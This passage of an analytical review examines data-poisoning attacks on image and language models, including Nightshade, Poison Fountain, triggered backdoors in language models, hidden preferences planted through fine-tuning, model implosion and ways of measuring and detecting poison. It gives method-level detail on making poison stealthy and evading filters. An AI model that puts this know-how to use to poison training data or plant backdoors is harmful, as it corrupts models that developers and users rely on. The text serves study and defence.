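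A drop in overall quality is also easier to measure than a targeted change. FID was already a standard test for image generators, so researchers could report a successful attack as a single number. To measure changes in particular features, Mohus and colleagues had to label the features in each generated picture with classifiers, whose mistakes added noise to the results.

### Did data poisoning really only degrade generators?

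In November 2025, Mohus and colleagues wrote that data poisoning of generators often prioritises overall degradation over fine control. Their evidence for this is thin, since they cite only the attack by Chaudhury and colleagues. They also wrote that all existing backdoors in generators required some control over the training process.

There were targeted exceptions years earlier. In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), which came before Chaudhury and colleagues' attack on GANs, Schuster and colleagues poisoned models that complete programmers' code. Just by adding files to the training data, they made the models recommend insecure options, such as a weak encryption mode, in contexts the attacker had chosen. The models' other suggestions remained useful.

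Mohus and colleagues describe a 2019 attack on a model that edits pictures. The model was trained on pairs of input and output pictures. The attacker put red traffic lights in some of the inputs and green ones in the matching outputs, so the model learned to turn red lights green. Mohus and colleagues consider this impractical because the attacker needs precise control over both pictures in a pair. That is a fair criticism of how much control over the data the attack requires, but the attacker did not have to change the loss to create the effect.

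Attacks on autoencoders also fit the claim poorly. An autoencoder uses an encoder to compress a picture into a latent code and a decoder to reconstruct it. Mohus and colleagues cite *LatentPoison* (Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta, 2017) as an example of an attack that impairs later classification, but that attack made a specific change to the picture. *LatentPoison* describes a single list of numbers that makes almost any face smile when added to its latent code. The attack could also remove smiles. A classifier recognised the new smiles with an average confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.79 for smiles the autoencoder had reconstructed normally.

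Creswell and colleagues aimed to make the altered faces look like normal output, although the unusually high confidence might make them detectable. Despite the name *LatentPoison*, the attacker intercepted and changed the latent code between the encoder and the decoder, not the training data. The training pictures stayed the same even in the versions the researchers called poisoning, where the attacker worked out the change while the autoencoder was still training.

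More exceptions had appeared by late 2025. By altering only the data, *Nightshade* changed what an image model drew for a chosen word, and *Silent Branding Attack* inserted logos. Mohus and colleagues cite experiments that planted backdoors in language models with about 250 documents, but those experiments also contradict the statement about training control. Their claim about degradation is reasonable for the few early studies of data-only attacks on GANs. It doesn't hold for code models, and it was already out of date for text-to-image models when they made it.

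### Model collapse needs no attacker

A generator can also get worse without anyone attacking it. Model collapse is the decline that occurs when developers repeatedly train new models on the output of earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe the training data in round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t}$$

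where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is that of the current model's output, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of synthetic data. This has the same form as the mixture that a poisoned generator learns. But an attacker chooses poison to achieve a goal, while the synthetic data here contain whatever errors the last model happened to make.

When a model trains on another model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose a breed of dog appears in one of every 1,000 pictures made by people, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. If the next training set consists of 1,000 pictures from this model, there is a 37% chance that none will show the breed, in which case the next model can't learn it. Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent the data perfectly and training doesn't find the best possible weights. In the extreme case, where a language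 model trains only on its own output, theory predicts that it will eventually assign all probability to a single outcome.

According to Xie and Hu, early signs of model collapse include less varied output and worse performance on rare subjects. Damage from altered pixels, by contrast, can affect common and rare subjects alike. Model collapse also differs from model implosion, in which an image generator breaks down after an attacker poisons many concepts.

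Fresh human data can prevent model collapse. Xie and Hu describe research in which models remained stable because each round kept enough real data, but they also cite findings that even a small share of synthetic data can cause some decline. Watermarking a model's output can also help by letting developers filter it out later, but it would not stop poison made from human text or photographs.

### Poison Fountain

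Poison Fountain is a current attempt to cause broad damage to language models. It generates faulty text and code, which website owners can serve to the crawlers that collect training data. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025.

Interest in Poison Fountain appears to be modest. In 25 Reddit communities, Zhang and colleagues found 64 posts that discussed it as a tool against AI, compared with 446 for Glaze and 465 for Nightshade. Poison Fountain has its own community, where its developer wrote more than half of the posts. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026. All 14 Poison Fountain documents in the Common Crawl archive came from the developer's server. The researchers also checked one independent site that served its output and found no record of that site in the archive.

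The poison is fluent, but 41.8% of the hand-checked text documents contained an invented fact. The cleaning pipeline that let most of Poison Fountain's code through doesn't check whether programs work. It takes code from public repositories rather than web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poisoned code there, but another tool already automates such uploads.

For text, how much of the poison got through depended heavily on the filter. Three public pipelines let through 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text. None of them removed text because it was false. Most of the rejections came from a rule that requires most words to contain a letter, which also removed an even larger share of genuine technical documentation. One classifier that rates educational value gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than real web text, 1.21 against 1.14.

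Nobody knows whether any of this has made a model worse, and Zhang and colleagues did not train one to test it. Backdoors have worked with 250 documents, but that is weak evidence that Poison Fountain's errors would degrade a model. The backdoor documents all taught the same association with a trigger absent from ordinary text, whereas Poison Fountain's errors vary and compete with correct text on the same subjects. Random wrong labels did surprisingly little harm to classifiers for a similar reason. A large enough supply of faulty code could still have an effect, especially on subjects with little correct material.

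The main argument for this kind of protest is about consent. Zhang and colleagues list the imitation of artists' styles, the lack of consent and the loss of work among the reasons for opposition to generative AI. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. Poisoned data harms companies that ignore it without affecting those that comply.

In communities that support AI, 14 posts criticised image cloaking, poisoning or crawler traps. Six of them doubted that the tools work, and none objected to their use in principle. One principled objection is that the harm would fall partly on people who had no say in how companies collected the data. A programmer who relies on a model's faulty code could lose work or introduce a security flaw. Small developers might suffer more than the large companies that the protest is aimed at, because they can afford less filtering.

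Protesters who run a shared service have to advertise it to attract website owners, but this can also expose it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers use those announcements to identify poisoned sources. Blocking the known addresses would not stop all of the service's output, because other websites can pass it on under their own names. Poison Fountain also writes new text for every request, so developers can't find its output by searching for copies of known samples.

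## What makes an attack targeted and what makes it stealthy

Researchers use "targeted" for two properties of an attack. The first is which inputs it affects. It can affect every prompt, only prompts about one concept, or only inputs that contain a trigger. The second is how it changes the output. It can produce garbage, replace content, add content, or produce normal-looking content with changed statistics.

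An attacker can control exactly when a model fails without controlling what it writes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models to write gibberish after a trigger and normal text otherwise. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues describe the gibberish as a collapse of the model's output distribution and the switch to German as a targeted shift, although both occur under equally narrow conditions.

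| Attack | When the effect appears | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels in a GAN's training pictures | In all outputs | Worse pictures |
| Pictures of cats captioned "dog" | For prompts that mention dogs | Replaced content |
| Logos blended into training pictures | Under any prompt | Added content |
| Associative poisoning, which changes how often two features occur together | Across all outputs | Changed statistics |
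| Triggered gibberish | Only with the trigger | Garbage |
| Triggered switch to German | Only with the trigger | Replaced content |

In research on classifiers, a targeted attack makes the model output one chosen label, and an untargeted attack makes it output any wrong label. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, point out that these two categories don't cover models that write whole passages, where an attacker may want to insert a word or add an insult.

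The difficulty of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants the image to show. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared backdoors in Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *BackdoorDM*. One method, BadT2I, succeeded 99.6% of the time at adding a patch to the picture and 91.3% at making it black and white, but only 40.3% at replacing a dog with a cat. They suggest that a change is easier to make when it doesn't conflict with the prompt.

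### Measuring success, leakage and damage

Three measures describe how precise an attack is. Let $A$ be the prompts on which the attacker wants the effect, $B$ the prompts on which the attacker doesn't, and $O$ a set of ordinary prompts. $M_p$ is the poisoned model, and $M_c$ is a model trained the same way on clean data. $S$ is 1 if an output shows the effect and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is a quality score.

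$$\text{Success} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}[S(M_p(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in A}[S(M_c(x))]$$

$$\text{Leakage} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[S(M_p(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in B}[S(M_c(x))]$$

$$\text{Quality loss} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in O}[Q(M_c(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{x\in O}[Q(M_p(x))]$$

A precise attack has high success and near-zero leakage and quality loss. If the attacker wants the effect on every prompt, as with the logos, $B$ is empty and leakage does not apply.

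A high success rate can hide damage to the rest of the image, so Lin and colleagues also measured how much of the rest of the prompt was preserved when the trigger was present. A backdoor called RickRolling replaced dogs with cats 96.8% of the time but preserved only 5.5% of the other details. A user who asked for a dog on a red sofa would usually get a cat, but the sofa would probably be missing. Another backdoor, EvilEdit, succeeded 61.1% of the time and preserved 85.3% of the other details.

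For the attack that switches output to German, Souly and colleagues measured leakage in two ways. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger that stay in the original language. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar to the trigger. Subtracting either from 100% gives the leakage. For the gibberish attack, they instead compared the perplexity of the same model's text with and without the trigger. This comparison needs no clean model, but it can't reveal damage that affects both kinds of text equally.

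Leakage can also take a form that the formula above misses. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a version of RickRolling that makes pictures black and white when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the poisoned model sometimes drew colour pictures for prompts that explicitly asked for black and white. The formula would count this as less of the effect, yet the attack has clearly damaged prompts it was supposed to leave alone. Chen and Zhu instead compare how well the two models' pictures match the same prompt $x$:

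$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, I_{\text{poisoned}}) - s(x, I_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $s$ is the CLIP alignment score, and both models start from the same random noise. A negative value means that poisoning has made the alignment worse.

The choice of test prompts matters as much as the formula. If 1% of the prompts in a general test ask for the damaged style, and their CLIP score falls from 0.33 to 0.23, the average for the whole test falls by only 0.001. Chen and Zhu avoided this dilution by testing 120 prompts close to the attacker's target and 120 matched neutral ones. They also measured how far the attack had shifted the model's encoding of each prompt. The average shift for prompts near the target was 9.4 times that for neutral prompts when the target was "black and white", but only 1.5 times when it was "dog".

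An effect can also spread to related content in the outputs. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained language models to favour a chosen entity, such as Catholicism, without a trigger. They asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourites and counted how often it named the target. A second count also included closely related answers, such as Christianity, so the difference between the counts shows how far the preference had spread. They also asked about the model's least favourite thing, because a model that simply repeated the name would give it there too. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero on the broader count.

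Measuring added content usually requires a detector. Jang and colleagues generated 100 pictures per model and reported the logo inclusion rate, the share in which a detector found the logo. People agreed with 85% of the detector's positive results, but they saw only pictures it had flagged, so this doesn't show how many logos it missed. Jang and colleagues gave no inclusion rate for a clean model. That rate was probably low, since they chose logos the original model could not draw, but false detections could have raised it above zero.

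Showing that an attack has left something unchanged is harder. Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned models for each attack and tested whether the frequency of each feature differed between the two groups. In one experiment on faces, the test for high cheekbones gave a p-value of about 0.31, which they took as confirmation that the frequency was the same. But the test only failed to find a difference, and it could have missed even a large one because the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 5.8% to 50.6% across the 20 models. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a stated limit, would be better evidence.

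The same kind of test found significant differences in FID in three of six experiments with yes-or-no features. The poisoned models had worse FID in two and better FID in one. Mohus and colleagues had defined stealth as the absence of significant differences, so these three attacks didn't fully meet their definition. They argue that a real victim would have no clean models for comparison and would notice only a large change.

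### Where poison can stay hidden

"Stealthy" is even vaguer than "targeted". According to Fendley and colleagues, researchers have used it to mean that the poison is hard to detect, that the poison rate is small, that the labels are correct, or that the model performs normally on clean inputs. *TooBad* (2026), which presents a backdoor for diffusion models, starts its assessment of stealth with the FID of images generated without the trigger. FID doesn't measure whether someone could spot the poison in the training data.

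A defender can look for poison in individual training items, in the dataset as a whole, and in the model's outputs. An attack that is invisible in one of these places may be obvious in another.

A reviewer can spot a cat captioned "dog" by checking that item alone, but clean-label poison is harder to catch this way because its labels look correct. Fendley and colleagues propose treating this as a matter of degree, measured by how many poisoned items a person would label the same way as the attacker did. Items that look innocent individually can still form a suspicious pattern. GPT-4o missed many of the logos in Jang and colleagues' training pictures when shown the pictures separately, but often detected the repetition when shown several together.

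The poison in Draganov and colleagues' experiments was hard to detect in individual items or in the dataset as a whole. It survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. A classifier trained to distinguish clean answers from those made for four targets was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Tests of the trained models sometimes revealed the attack, but they worked less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

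In the outputs, a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, while associative poisoning shows only in the statistics of a large set.

### Access, amount and persistence

Comparisons between attacks should also account for the access the attacker needs. EvilEdit is a training-control attack because the attacker has to edit the model's weights directly. Judged only by time and data, it looks like the least demanding attack in Lin and colleagues' comparison, since it planted its backdoor in 17 seconds without any poisoned data.

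Among data-only attacks, the poison count matters most for some and the poison rate for others. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents determined whether a backdoor worked, almost regardless of how much clean data the model was trained on. Draganov and colleagues found that the rate mattered more for a preference without a trigger, as 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000 (both 40%). The difference could arise because clean data dilute a general preference but not a backdoor whose trigger they never contain. The attacker in Draganov and colleagues' main experiments also had unusual control, because the whole fine-tuning set was poison.

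Persistence measures whether the effect survives later changes to the model. Fendley and colleagues define it as

$$\text{Persistence}_\delta = \text{ASR}(\delta(M_p))$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and $\delta$ is a change such as further training or a defence. The result can depend on when someone measures it. Several of Souly and colleagues' backdoors started with almost perfect success, but they faded at different speeds during further training on clean data, and one that faded faster at first was later stronger than another.

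### Can a defender check every pair of features?

Mohus and colleagues rank attacks by what a simple detector would need to know about the clean training set in order to notice a change. If the dataset has $N$ items and $M$ features, the levels are:

| Level | What the attack changes | What the detector must know | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The number of items | The size of the clean dataset | $N$ | Nothing (constant) |
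| 1 | How often a single feature occurs | The frequency of each feature | $NM$ | $M$ |
| 2 | How often two features occur together, but not how often each occurs | The frequency of each pair | $NM^2$ | $M^2$ |

A level 2 attack might make smiles and hats appear together more often without changing the number of smiles or hats. Mohus and colleagues argue that a detector for such attacks is infeasible in practice because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. But by their formula, the computation grows only with the square of that number.

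The check would be easy for CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces that they used. Its 40 labelled attributes make $40 \times 39 / 2 = 780$ pairs. Checking every pair in each of the 121,599 training pictures would take about 95 million comparisons, which an ordinary laptop could do in seconds. Even 10,000 features would require only about 6 trillion comparisons, well within reach of a single graphics processor. Level 2 covers only pairs. If the detector had to check combinations of any size, the number of comparisons would grow exponentially with the number of features, and 40 features already have more than a trillion combinations. Mohus and colleagues themselves propose a defence that measures the association between every pair of labelled attributes.

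The lack of labels is a bigger problem. Pictures from the web don't come with a list of 40 attributes, and an attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled, such as the direction of the light and the colour of the background. A defender could train classifiers to label more features but would first have to guess which ones the attacker chose.

Even with labels, a defender needs a trusted reference for how often attributes such as smiles and lipstick should occur together, because the detector can only calculate how often they do in a given dataset. Mohus and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that some genuine associations may be stronger than the ones an attacker adds. A defender who had the whole clean dataset as a reference could train on it instead of checking the suspect one.

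A small trusted sample would still help. A defender with 1,000 clean, labelled pictures could compare all 780 correlations with those in the suspect dataset. At the usual 5% significance level, about 39 pairs would raise false alarms even without poison. With a threshold strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the test would start to pick up changes in correlation of about 0.13 and would probably miss much smaller ones.

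The levels also don't account for the size of a change. Mohus and colleagues give Shafahi and colleagues' clean-label attack as an example of level 1, but one poison image among 1,801 training images would barely change the frequency of any feature. A detector that knew all the correct frequencies could easily miss it.

### How many outputs a tester needs

Suppose a clean model draws a particular logo in 1% of its pictures and a suspect model draws it in 5%. A tester wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing the difference (the power). The number of pictures needed from each model is approximately

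$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.05$ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for this significance level and power. The answer is about 280 pictures from each model. On average, the clean model's set would contain about 3 logos and the suspect model's 14. With only 100 pictures from each model, the chance of noticing would be about 40%, although 100 is plenty for the much higher rates that Jang and colleagues usually measured.

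Smaller changes take far more pictures to detect. If the rate rose from 1% to only 2%, the tester would need about 2,300 pictures from each model. An imperfect detector also increases the number needed. If it missed half of the logos and wrongly reported a logo in 1% of the other pictures, the tester would need about 980 pictures from each model, instead of 280, to notice the original rise from 1% to 5%.

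These numbers apply only if the tester knows what to look for. Checking a list of 1,000 possible logos would require a stricter threshold, but only about 860 pictures from each model if the detector were perfect. Generating more pictures won't help the tester find a logo that isn't on the list.

The calculation also treats the clean model's rate as fixed, but training is partly random, so two models can differ even if neither is poisoned. The wide range in Mohus and colleagues' cheekbone rates suggests that such differences can be large. With 280 pictures from each model, a tester can learn that two models differ, but not that poison is the cause. Identifying poison as the cause would require several clean models, and each model in Mohus and colleagues' experiments took four to eight days to train on one graphics processor.

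## Changing what a prompt word produces, and how many such changes break a model

Nightshade, which Shan and colleagues released in 2023 and published at a security conference in 2024, changes what an image model draws for a chosen word. After an attack on "dog", the model might draw cats when asked for dogs. This data-only attack needs no trigger.

Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade for artists and other rights holders. They argue that if unlicensed pictures can damage a model, developers have a financial reason to pay for licensed ones. The University of Cambridge (2025) reported almost nine million combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, but also that researchers had found weaknesses in both tools.

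### Why a single word is an easy target

Most concepts appear in only a small share of the pictures in a large training set, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of about 600 million captioned pictures, and found that over 92% of concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000. An attacker targeting one concept has to compete only with the clean pictures of that concept.

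Poisoned pictures compete with even fewer clean ones when a developer updates an existing model. In their experiments on pretrained models, Shan and colleagues continued the training on 100,000 clean pictures plus the poison. If those clean pictures were typical of LAION-Aesthetic, a concept that appears in 0.04% of them would have had about 40, and 50 poisoned pictures would have outnumbered them.

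The simplest way to change what a prompt word produces is dirty-label poison, such as pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Attacks with 1,000 such pictures succeeded more than 90% of the time on pretrained models. The models are from 2022 and 2023, so these results are dated.

### How Nightshade disguises the poison

Nightshade uses clean-label poison. It starts with a real picture $x$ of the attacked concept, such as a dog, and a picture $x_a$ of the concept that is to replace it, such as a cat. It then searches for a small change $\delta$ to the dog picture that solves

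$$\min_\delta \; D\big(\mathcal{E}(x+\delta),\,\mathcal{E}(x_a)\big) \quad \text{subject to } P(x+\delta,\,x)\le\kappa$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is an image encoder, $D$ is the distance between two encodings, and $P$ estimates how different two pictures look to a person. A diffusion model trains on the encoding, so it learns to connect "dog" with cat-like features.

Nightshade's formula is almost the same as the one for encoder attacks such as Glaze, but it restricts the choice of $x_a$. Nightshade pushes all the poison images for a word towards typical pictures of a single unrelated concept.

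This consistency explains much of its strength, because the effects of varied clean pictures partly cancel out. Suppose every picture pushes the weights by one unit. If 10,000 clean pictures push in unrelated directions, their combined push is only about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ units, the same as that of 100 poisoned pictures that all push in one direction.

Real clean pictures don't push at random, since they all pull the model back towards dogs once it starts to drift. But in a fully trained model their pushes cancel out, which is the balance in Lu, Kamath and Yu's equation without the poison. The poison therefore meets little resistance at the start of an update, and the pull from clean data grows only as the model moves.

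Shan and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data. On average, Nightshade's success rate passed 90% once the poison amounted to 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. A generator that reproduced the proportions in its training data exactly would change only about 2% of its outputs for that concept.

If the same ratio held for a concept with 240,000 related pictures, an attacker would need about 4,800 poisoned ones. Fifty poisoned pictures may be enough to corrupt an update, but they probably wouldn't corrupt a model trained from scratch on all of LAION-Aesthetic.

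### What the attack achieves

With 50 poisoned pictures, Nightshade succeeded 70 to 80% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim will train. When Shan and colleagues made poisoned pictures with one model and used them against another, the success rate stayed above 70% in every combination. The effect also faded slowly. After further training on 200,000 clean pictures, the success rate was still 84%.

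Shan and colleagues write that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures can give an attacker complete control over what Stable Diffusion XL draws for a prompt. Their success rates support a weaker claim, because the automatic test also counts ruined pictures as successes. The sample pictures show convincing replacements, such as cakes in place of hats, but the success rates don't measure how common these are.

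The measure can also understate the damage. Human raters found some pictures less usable even though the classifier still recognised the requested object. For example, the measure would count a recognisable picture of a dog with melted legs as a failed attack, although few users would want it.

### Bleed-through to related words

An attack on one word also affects words with similar meanings, an effect Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. They attacked concepts in Stable Diffusion XL and then tested other concepts at different distances from the attacked one, measured between the text encoder's representations of the two words. Synonyms are close together by this measure.

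| Distance from attacked concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 poisoned pictures | With 200 | With 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The 5 to 6% failure rate in the last row is no higher than a clean model's can be, so there is no sign of damage to distant words. But added together, the failures in the middle rows are equivalent to completely losing about 24 of the 70 nearest concepts with 100 poisoned pictures, and about 45 with 300.

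Bleed-through probably occurs because the network receives captions as encodings rather than words. "Dog" and "puppy" have similar encodings, so a network that learns a new response to one will usually respond similarly to the other. Bleed-through also affects related terms that aren't synonyms. After an attack on "fantasy art", the model also generated the wrong images for "dragon" and for the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan.

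Bleed-through to related words helps an artist who wants to deter scraping, because a user can't avoid the damage by typing "puppy" instead of "dog". It is a flaw for an attacker who wants a precise, hidden change, because it also changes outputs the attacker meant to leave alone, and adding more poison increases the bleed-through.

### From one word to every word

Shan and colleagues next attacked many concepts in the same model. They measured the FID of Stable Diffusion XL on general prompts:

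| Poisoned concepts | FID | Average rise per added concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 | – |
| 100 | 28.5 | 0.135 |
| 250 | 39.6 | 0.074 |
| 500 | 47.4 | 0.031 |

The model with 500 poisoned concepts scored almost as badly as pure noise, which scores 49.4. This degradation is called model implosion, although the scores show no sudden collapse. The first 100 concepts did the most damage, and later ones added less, partly because the score was approaching that of noise.

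Overlapping bleed-through could account for some of this. In the earlier test, attacking one concept damaged about 70 of 2,000 others, or 3.5%. If an attacker picked 100 concepts at random and their neighbourhoods were independent, any other concept would have a 97% chance of being near at least one. With 500, it would have 17 or 18 attacked neighbours on average. Most would be in the outer band, where a single attack spoils only a minority of pictures, but the effects could accumulate.

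*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different explanation. Some of the same researchers made Nightshade, so the experiments are a follow-up and not an independent check.

Cross-attention maps show which parts of a picture the model associates with a word. After an attack that replaced birds with chandeliers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the map for "bird" had the outline of a chandelier. In another model, where the attack targeted "fish", the map for "bird" still showed a bird. With hundreds of poisoned concepts, the maps turned into scattered dots, even for words nobody had attacked, such as "seashell" and "balloon". When a prompt named two objects, their maps looked almost the same, which suggests that the model could no longer distinguish between the words.

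Ding and colleagues describe seashells and balloons as unrelated to every poisoned concept because both were more than 4.8 away from each one. That threshold comes from the Nightshade study's measurements of synonyms. If the two studies use the same scale, a distance of 5 falls in a range where a single attack succeeded 69% of the time. The two examples therefore don't rule out overlapping bleed-through.

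### Implosion as an alignment problem

Ding and colleagues treat cross-attention as a task of matching two graphs. One contains captions and the other contains pictures, and the links within each graph show how similar its items are. Training has to find a mapping from captions to pictures, and the training pairs serve as examples of correct matches. The measure of how hard this is, Alignment Difficulty, has two parts:

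$$\text{AD} = \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i,y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\gamma}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\big|$$

Here $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its caption, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The first part is the average mismatch between a picture and its caption. The second compares pairs of examples and is high when similar pictures have very different captions or very different pictures have similar captions. Each distance $D$ comes from CLIP and lies between 0 and 1. Ding and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.8, so the first part gets more weight.

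Poisoning one concept hardly changes the total. If 1% of the data is poison, the first part can add at most $0.8 \times 0.01 = 0.008$, compared with 0.441 for the clean data, and the change in the second part is negligible. The poisoned data should be about as easy to learn as clean data, so the model learns the false association and keeps its other associations. This fits the observation that an attack on "fish" did not affect "bird".

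Ding and colleagues proved that some choice of poison makes Alignment Difficulty rise with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof assumes that clean concepts are well separated and that each poisoned concept gets a fixed number of poisoned pictures.

The step from difficulty to implosion is a conjecture. Ding and colleagues suggest that past some point, the associations become too tangled for the model to learn separately, so it produces a weighted average of everything connected to a word. An average of a bird, a chandelier and a bicycle doesn't look like any recognizable object. The theory can't predict when this will happen, because the point depends on the model.

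The mixture formula for a perfectly trained generator doesn't account for implosion. Under that formula, a word with no poisoned pictures has $\alpha = 0$ and doesn't change, however many other words an attacker poisons. So implosion has to come from the model's failure to keep the words separate.

### How well the explanation holds up

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 pictures, with 40 poisoned ones for each attacked concept. A generated picture matched its prompt if its CLIP score was above a threshold that 90% of the original model's pictures passed. The table shows the results for concepts that were not attacked:

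| Poisoned concepts | Poison rate | AD, dirty-label | Pictures that match, dirty-label | AD, clean-label | Pictures that match, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 0.441 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 0.446 | 71.7% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 0.453 | 62.5% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 0.465 | 54.8% |

The attacks also no longer harmed the targeted words much more than others. With 100 concepts poisoned by dirty-label attacks, 63.8% of the pictures for attacked words matched their prompts, compared with 65.6% for other words. The poison, which was deliberately limited to a small amount per concept, mostly caused general damage.

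Within each type of poison, performance fell as Alignment Difficulty rose. Ding and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the poison rate also rose, from 8% to 40%. The first part of Alignment Difficulty is an average over all training pairs, so it closely follows the poison rate. From the dirty-label figures, the average mismatch works out at about 0.98 for each poisoned pair at all three rates, compared with 0.51 for a clean pair. A count of mislabelled pictures would have correlated with the damage almost as well.

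The second part of the measure, which could in principle detect tangled associations, fell slightly as the number of poisoned concepts grew, from 0.149 to 0.144 with dirty-label poison. Ding and colleagues suggest that it fell because random changes in the structure partly cancel out.

Alignment Difficulty also ranks the two kinds of poison in the wrong order. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts did more damage than dirty-label poison in 100, but its score is lower, at 0.465 against 0.470. This is probably because the measure uses CLIP, whereas clean-label poison targets the encoder inside the image model. CLIP may still represent a poisoned image of a dog as a dog, while the image model's encoder represents it as something closer to a cat.

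Better evidence that variety matters comes from an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When eight categories were poisoned, leaving 32% of the training data mislabelled, a model trained from scratch still drew the two clean categories correctly 87% of the time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much worse on clean concepts with only 8% dirty-label poison. Ding and colleagues argue that ten simple labels are easy enough to learn even when many are wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the models, pictures and tests all differed, and because poisoning just two CIFAR-10 categories had cut accuracy on the other eight from 96% to 62%.

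Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, give more mixed support. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 pictures from 100 categories. When they poisoned ten categories, accuracy on clean ones fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. It fell to 56.7% with 50 poisoned categories and 19.0% with 100, but a collapse is unsurprising in the last case because every picture in the fine-tuning set had a wrong label.

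None of the main experiments kept the total amount of poison fixed while spreading it over more concepts. Such an experiment would distinguish between the two explanations. If variety causes implosion, the damage to other words should grow even though the poison rate stays the same.

### How general implosion is

Implosion, whatever its cause, occurred in several models, and models trained from scratch also degraded. Implosion did not require poisoning very common words. When Ding and colleagues poisoned the 500 words ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, the model did about as badly on clean prompts as when they poisoned the 500 most common words.

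The form of the damage varied. Stable Diffusion 2.1 often drew a single block of colour. With 100 poisoned concepts, only 28.8% of its pictures passed a test of visual quality, down from 95.0% before poisoning. But 85.4% passed the prompt-matching test, so some pictures that pass that test are probably ones no user would want. With 500 poisoned concepts, 47.3% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures still matched their prompts, so it held up better than the earlier FID results might suggest.

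Undoing the damage is slow. Ding and colleagues took a model that had imploded under clean-label poison and trained it further on clean data. The share of generated pictures that matched their prompts rose from 56.6% to 66.0% after training on 5,000 clean pictures, but only to 73.3% after 30,000, well short of the original 90%. They recommend going back to a version saved before the attack, which works only if the developer has kept one and knows when the attack began.

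Neither study shows what the same poison would do in a much larger update. One hundred concepts with 40 pictures each come to 4,000 pictures, which is 8% of 50,000 but only 0.08% of 5 million. A coordinated group of artists could easily produce 4,000 pictures, but would find it far harder to supply 8% of a company's training data.

### When spread gives the attacker away

Nightshade's users may not mind if a developer notices the damage, but an attacker who wants a company to deploy the poisoned model wants it to go unnoticed. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a model to draw hateful memes for ordinary requests and then passes it on to others. This attacker controls the whole fine-tuning process, which requires much more access than Nightshade does.

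The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2 on small sets of meme pictures captioned with prompts for a cat or a dog. They measured success by how closely the output resembled the chosen meme, which is a stricter test than checking whether the requested animal was missing. With one antisemitic meme, five pictures were enough to produce an average similarity of 77%. With another meme, the score was only 53%.

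A score of 53% is hard to interpret on its own, because by a similar measure the clean model's pictures of cats and trucks were already 60% alike. The scores near 80% are more convincing, and the sample pictures clearly show the memes.

The attack worked but wasn't hidden. With 20 pictures of the antisemitic meme, the model's FID on ordinary prompts rose from 40.4 to 91.9. (Wu and colleagues used only 2,000 pictures per test, so these values aren't comparable with those for Nightshade.) After an attack on "cat", requests for dogs, aeroplanes and trucks also produced pictures that resembled the meme. A company that tried a few prompts would probably notice and reject the model before the memes reached its users.

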